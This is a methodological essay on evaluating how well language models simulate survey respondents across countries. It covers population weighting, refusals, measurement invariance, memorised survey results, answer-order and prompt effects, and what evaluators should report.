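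Some of the clearest evidence comes from *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026), a study of a million fictitious Korean personas that NVIDIA released in April 2026. Song and Hong sorted the personas into 204 cells by sex, age group and province, then calculated the total variation distance between this distribution and official statistics on adults. The personas answered no survey questions, so the results show only whether a panel built from them would have the right mix of people.

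Korea has several official counts, and the distance depended on which one Song and Hong used:

| Official count, autumn 2024 | Who is included | Distance from the personas |
|---|---|---|
| Census, Korean nationals | Nationals who usually live in Korea | 0.0056 |
| Resident register | Nationals with a registered address, including those living abroad | 0.0083 |
| Census, total population | Everyone who has lived in Korea for at least three months, including 1.9 million foreign adults | 0.0142 |

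The date of the reference data also mattered. The census distribution of Korean nationals moved by 0.0127 between 2024 and 2025, more than twice the personas' distance from the 2024 figures. The personas seemed to include too few people aged 70 and over when compared with the resident register for April 2026 (15.2% against 16.3%), but the shortage almost disappeared when they were compared with the register for January 2025. An evaluator with only the newer figures might have concluded that the software underrepresented old people, when in fact the population had aged.

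All these distances are small. Even a random sample of a million people from the official distribution would differ from it by about 0.005, so the closest match is about as good as chance allows. But opinions can also change from one survey to the next. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) compared simulated answers with the American National Election Studies of 2020 and 2024. On gun regulation, the simulated rate of socially desirable answers was above the real rate in one year and below it in the other, so the direction of the apparent bias depended on the survey year.

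The simulated panel and the survey can also cover different people. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) simulated a panel of all UK adults, but the survey figures on online activities covered only internet users, so even a perfect simulation would report fewer online activities than the survey did. Doudkin therefore left this comparison out of the main results.

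### Weights within and between countries

Pollsters can weight a national sample by cell or by raking. Cell weighting gives every combination of traits, such as women over 70 in Seoul, its official share. Raking requires only the official totals for sex, age and province, and adjusts the weights one trait at a time until all three match. Raking reduced the distance between the Korean personas and the April 2026 register from 0.0181 to 0.0073, and cell weighting reduced it to zero by construction. Cell weighting fails if a cell is empty, as 25 of 2,754 cells were when Song and Hong used single years of age.

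Neither method changes the answers within a cell. Song and Hong cite a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age alone barely reduced systematic bias.

An average over several countries also needs a weight for each country. *Bringing Values Back In* (Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, 2008) lists 2,046 respondents in Ireland and 2,052 in Great Britain for the first round of the European Social Survey. Weighting every respondent equally would give the two countries almost the same influence, although Great Britain has more than ten times as many people.

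The choice can change which model scores better. Suppose one country has 80 million people and another has 20 million, and a survey asks both a yes-or-no question. An evaluator tells two models to answer as people from each country:

| | Large country, "yes" | Small country, "yes" | Average distance, equal weight per country | Average distance, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 80% | – | – |
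| Model M | 35% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.10 |
| Model N | 45% | 75% | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Model N scores better if countries are weighted equally, but model M scores better if people are. Weighting cells equally can change the scores again. If the large country's survey fills twelve cells and the small country's fills only four, the large country gets three-quarters of the weight. If each model's error is the same in every cell of a country, M scores 0.11 and N scores 0.13. M does better here partly because the large country's survey had enough respondents to fill more cells.

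Weighting countries by population suits a claim about the average person across both countries, while weighting them equally suits a claim about the average country. Wightman and colleagues used weights to correct each national sample but chose not to weight countries by population, because they didn't want large countries to drive the results. That was reasonable for a study comparing countries. If evaluators publish a separate score for each country, readers can apply whichever weights fit their question.

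### Missing answers and refusals

People skip questions or say they don't know, and models sometimes refuse to answer. Suppose 40% of people say yes, 40% say no and 20% don't know, while a model says yes 25% of the time, says no 25% of the time and refuses 50% of the time. If the evaluator drops the missing answers, both distributions become 50–50 and the total variation distance between them is zero. Counting the missing answers as a third option makes the distance 0.30.

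Neither treatment is always right. A person who says "don't know" may have no opinion, while a model may refuse because its developer trained it to avoid the topic. It is safer to report the distance between people's substantive answers and the model's, along with the rate of missing answers for each.

In Wightman and colleagues' European study, refusal rates ranged from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. Removing the eight items that at least one model never answered lowered GPT-5.5's average score from 0.607 to 0.581, but hardly changed Claude Opus 4.7's (0.746 to 0.745). GPT-5.5's drop of 0.026 is almost three times the study's average gap between women and men. The removal also moved GPT-5.2 from ninth place to seventh. Most of the removed items were about controversial topics or specific institutions, so scores on the remaining items may be a poor measure of how well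 the models represent people on those subjects.

### Whether a question measures the same thing

Even complete and well-weighted answers may not be comparable between countries. A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in each country. Researchers usually test this with several questions that are meant to reflect one underlying value. For a person in country $c$, the answer $x$ to one of those questions is

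$$x = \tau_c + \lambda_c\,\xi + \varepsilon$$

Here $\xi$ is how much the person holds the value, $\lambda_c$ is how strongly the answer depends on it, $\tau_c$ is the question's starting level in that country, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else that affects the answer. Davidov and colleagues describe three levels of invariance:

- Configural invariance means that the same questions reflect the same value in every country.
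- Metric invariance means that $\lambda_c$ is also equal everywhere, so researchers can compare how values relate to other things, such as age or voting.
- Scalar invariance means that $\tau_c$ is equal too, which researchers need before they can compare averages.

Suppose one country's translation makes a statement about security sound more extreme, so people there rate it half a point lower. The country's average falls by half a point even if its people value security as much as people elsewhere.

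Davidov and colleagues tested the 21 value questions of the European Social Survey in 20 countries. They could distinguish only seven of Schwartz's ten values, because some neighbouring values were too closely correlated. The seven passed the configural and metric tests but failed the scalar test, which requires equal starting levels across countries. Adding that requirement lowered a standard measure of fit, for which 1 is best, from 0.91 to 0.82.

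Averages may still be comparable among a few countries. Davidov and colleagues could compare Denmark and Spain on all seven values after allowing the starting levels of five questions to differ between the countries. Spaniards rated security 0.91 points higher than Danes did on a six-point scale. Belgium and Spain were comparable on only five of the seven values.

The World Values Survey has a more serious problem. Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, found little evidence that its answers reflect the two value orientations behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. They found that a revised pair did better, but still considered the measures comparable only among a small number of advanced post-industrial democracies. If a model is closer to Finland than to Jordan on that map, some of the difference may therefore come from the questions measuring different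 things in each country. Minkov and colleagues' objection to such tests applies here too, but anyone who uses the map should still check whether the model is also closer to Finland on the individual questions.

To compare a model with one country on one survey item, an evaluator needs the model and the respondents to have answered the same question, but doesn't need invariance across countries. A model given the question in English may not be answering quite what people were asked in Bengali. Greater fluency in the local language doesn't guarantee a closer match to respondents. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) compared models with World Values Survey answers in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Google's Gemma models matched respondents more closely when the models were better at the language, but the results for OpenAI's models and the open OLMo models were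 inconsistent.

### Old surveys and memorised results

The World Values Survey wave that most recent evaluations use ran from 2017 to 2022, and some of its interviews took place during the Covid-19 pandemic. A model can score too low because opinion has changed since then, or too high because developers may have trained it on the published results.

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* expresses accuracy as an equivalent number of interviews. Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were worth 345 interviews on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, but 13 to 79 on each of six other survey programmes. Memorisation is a plausible explanation because researchers cite the General Social Survey widely, but 21 questions are too few to be sure.

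The study also used 250 questions that pollsters asked in October and November 2026, after developers had trained all the models. The models' ranking was nearly the same as on older surveys, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Memorisation may therefore inflate some scores with little effect on which model scores highest. The best model was worth 49 interviews on the new polls and 23 on the older surveys. The new polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where every model did better, so this difference doesn't show that models predict new opinions better.

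A recent survey can be much more accurate than a model. For 44 questions that a weekly American poll repeated within five weeks, the earlier result was as accurate as 286 interviews, while models given no poll results in the prompt were as accurate as 18 to 86. Evaluators should therefore include the earlier result as a baseline when there is one.

Using recent survey waves reduces the risk of memorisation but doesn't remove it. *When Synthetic Users Fail* restricts its General Social Survey data to 2016–2024 for this reason and describes the protection as partial. The models Doudkin tested declined to recite published tables, but could still have relied on what they had learned from them. Doudkin therefore calculated unpublished figures for three narrow demographic groups, and found that neither a simulated panel nor a direct estimate from the model was more accurate than repeating the national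 figures.

The prompt can also reveal answers. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reports that the persona descriptions contained information about the answers to seven European Social Survey questions. When the researchers removed that information, the correlation between simulated and real answers to one of these questions fell from 0.854 to 0.038.

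### Answer order, scales and prompts

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether the layout of a question changes a model's apparent culture. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, each with four ordered options. They reversed the order of the options and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the option's text.

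For comparison, they calculated that average answers across 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the format often moved the models' answers by more than this. Two models' scores could therefore differ only because their evaluators used different formats.

The models Khan and colleagues tested are now obsolete, and their method may have exaggerated the instability. They set the temperature to zero, so each model nearly always gave its most likely answer. If a change of layout shifts a model's probabilities for two options from 51–49 to 49–51, the recorded answer changes completely while the underlying distribution barely moves. But when Williams and colleagues sampled many answers, reversing the scale still changed the average answer by about 0.20 on a range from 0 to 1, though their base model was small.

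Williams and colleagues dealt with this by reversing the options in half of the samples and converting the answers back. This is sensible, but it can hide a serious fault. On a four-point question, a model that always picks the first option would end up with half its answers at 1 and half at 4. It would perfectly match a country split evenly between the two extremes, even though its answers didn't depend on the question. Evaluators should therefore report the result for each order as well as the average.

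The order of the answer options can reverse an experiment's conclusion. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on different mixtures of opinion texts and measured how their agreement scores changed. In most cases, reversing the order of the options reversed the direction of the change.

The answer options offered to the model also affect the result. Mazeika and colleagues earlier made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and it appeared to value some nationalities more than others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries using two scales. GPT-4o again showed preferences on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale. Neither result can be taken as GPT-4o's true view, because a forced choice can exaggerate a weak preference and a neutral option can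 hide one. When the reference is a survey, the model should get the same options as the respondents.

Copying a survey's scale can cause problems. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) found that models couldn't reliably spread probabilities over ten-point scales, which the World Values Survey often uses. Answers also changed with the capitalisation of "God" and the spelling of "organisation", so the study combined results from 6 to 20 versions of each question.

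The best way to present a questionnaire varies by model. In *QSTN* (2025), showing related questions together improved one model's match with subgroups by about 8% over asking them one at a time. Phi-4-mini did best with questions in sequence, while Gemma 3 4B did best with single questions. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found the closest match when models reasoned before answering and evaluators sampled the answers, and it recommends at least 100 samples. But it also found that the resulting sets of answers were more orderly than people's.

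For questions that let people tick several answers, Doudkin compared panels that ticked options with panels that gave a probability for each option. On three surveys, 66 of 128 options got no ticks from the first kind of panel. In two of five models' panels, for example, nobody reported visiting an emergency room, although 22.1% of real American respondents did. Asking for probabilities reduced the average error by 4.5 to 7.3 percentage points on the two surveys that didn't limit the number of ticks. On a survey that allowed at most two ticks, it increased the error for two of three models until Doudkin scaled the probabilities down to fit the limit.

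The instruction to represent a country can affect the score as much as the format does. When Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from 15 countries, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the countries' answers were from one another. When software optimised the prompts using half of the human data, the ratio fell to 1.94. A model may therefore get a low steering score because the prompt was poor, or a high one because the prompt was written using human data.

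### Closed questions and open answers

People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, so some researchers prefer to let models answer freely. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) asked five models the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, using four formats. The models answered as a person from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. For the open formats, GPT-4o matched each answer to a survey option, and a manual check of 200 answers found these matches 95.7% accurate.

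These are the scores for three of the models on Germany, prompted in English, where 100 is a perfect match:

| Model | Closed | Closed, options reversed | Open, must take a stance | Open, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.4 | 74.7 | 62.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4 | 68.9 | 74.7 | 58.7 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 64.4 | 59.8 | 75.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 leads Llama 3.3 by 32 points on the ordinary closed questions, but with free answers the two are equal and GPT-4 is slightly ahead of both.

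Kabir and colleagues conclude that models match cultures better in less constrained formats. The evidence for this is modest. In English, an open format gave the best score in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and country, and five of those ten were for the United States. Two of the four formats were open, so one of them would score best about half the time by chance. The open prompts also changed the question by replacing the rating from 1 to 10 with a request for an opinion on a statement such as "Abortion is always justifiable."

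Between 5% and 7% of open answers for Germany and the United States fitted no survey option, mostly on questions about God and abortion. This never happened for Bangladesh. Kabir and colleagues suggest that such answers reflect secular societies that value personal choice. That is possible, but the Germans and Americans in the survey did answer these questions on a scale. The models may instead have given the cautious answers that their developers trained them to give.

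Open-ended answers are better evidence of what a chatbot's users will read, but answers to closed questions are easier to compare with a survey, because the survey's respondents answered closed questions too.

### What to report

Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their design before running an evaluation, so they can't pick the format with the most striking result. They also suggest having someone try to overturn the finding with small changes to the method. For others to reproduce a score, the evaluator should publish:

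- the population, including age limits, residence and citizenship rules, and the dates of the interviews
- the survey, wave and question numbers, with the wording and language that people and models each received
- the weights within countries and between countries or cells, and the number of respondents in each group
- the rates of missing answers and refusals, what the evaluator did with them, and any questions removed
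- the model's exact version, the date of the test, the full prompts and any persona descriptions
- the order and labels of the options, the temperature, the number of runs, and the method for turning text into survey answers
- the distance measure, its noise floor and the baselines
- the date when the survey results became public, compared with the end of the model's training data
- the raw answers, with a separate score for each question and country

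The evaluator should repeat the test with several reasonable prompts and option orders, and publish the range of scores. If model M scores between 0.10 and 0.18 depending on the format, and model N between 0.12 and 0.16, the test hasn't shown that either one represents the population better.
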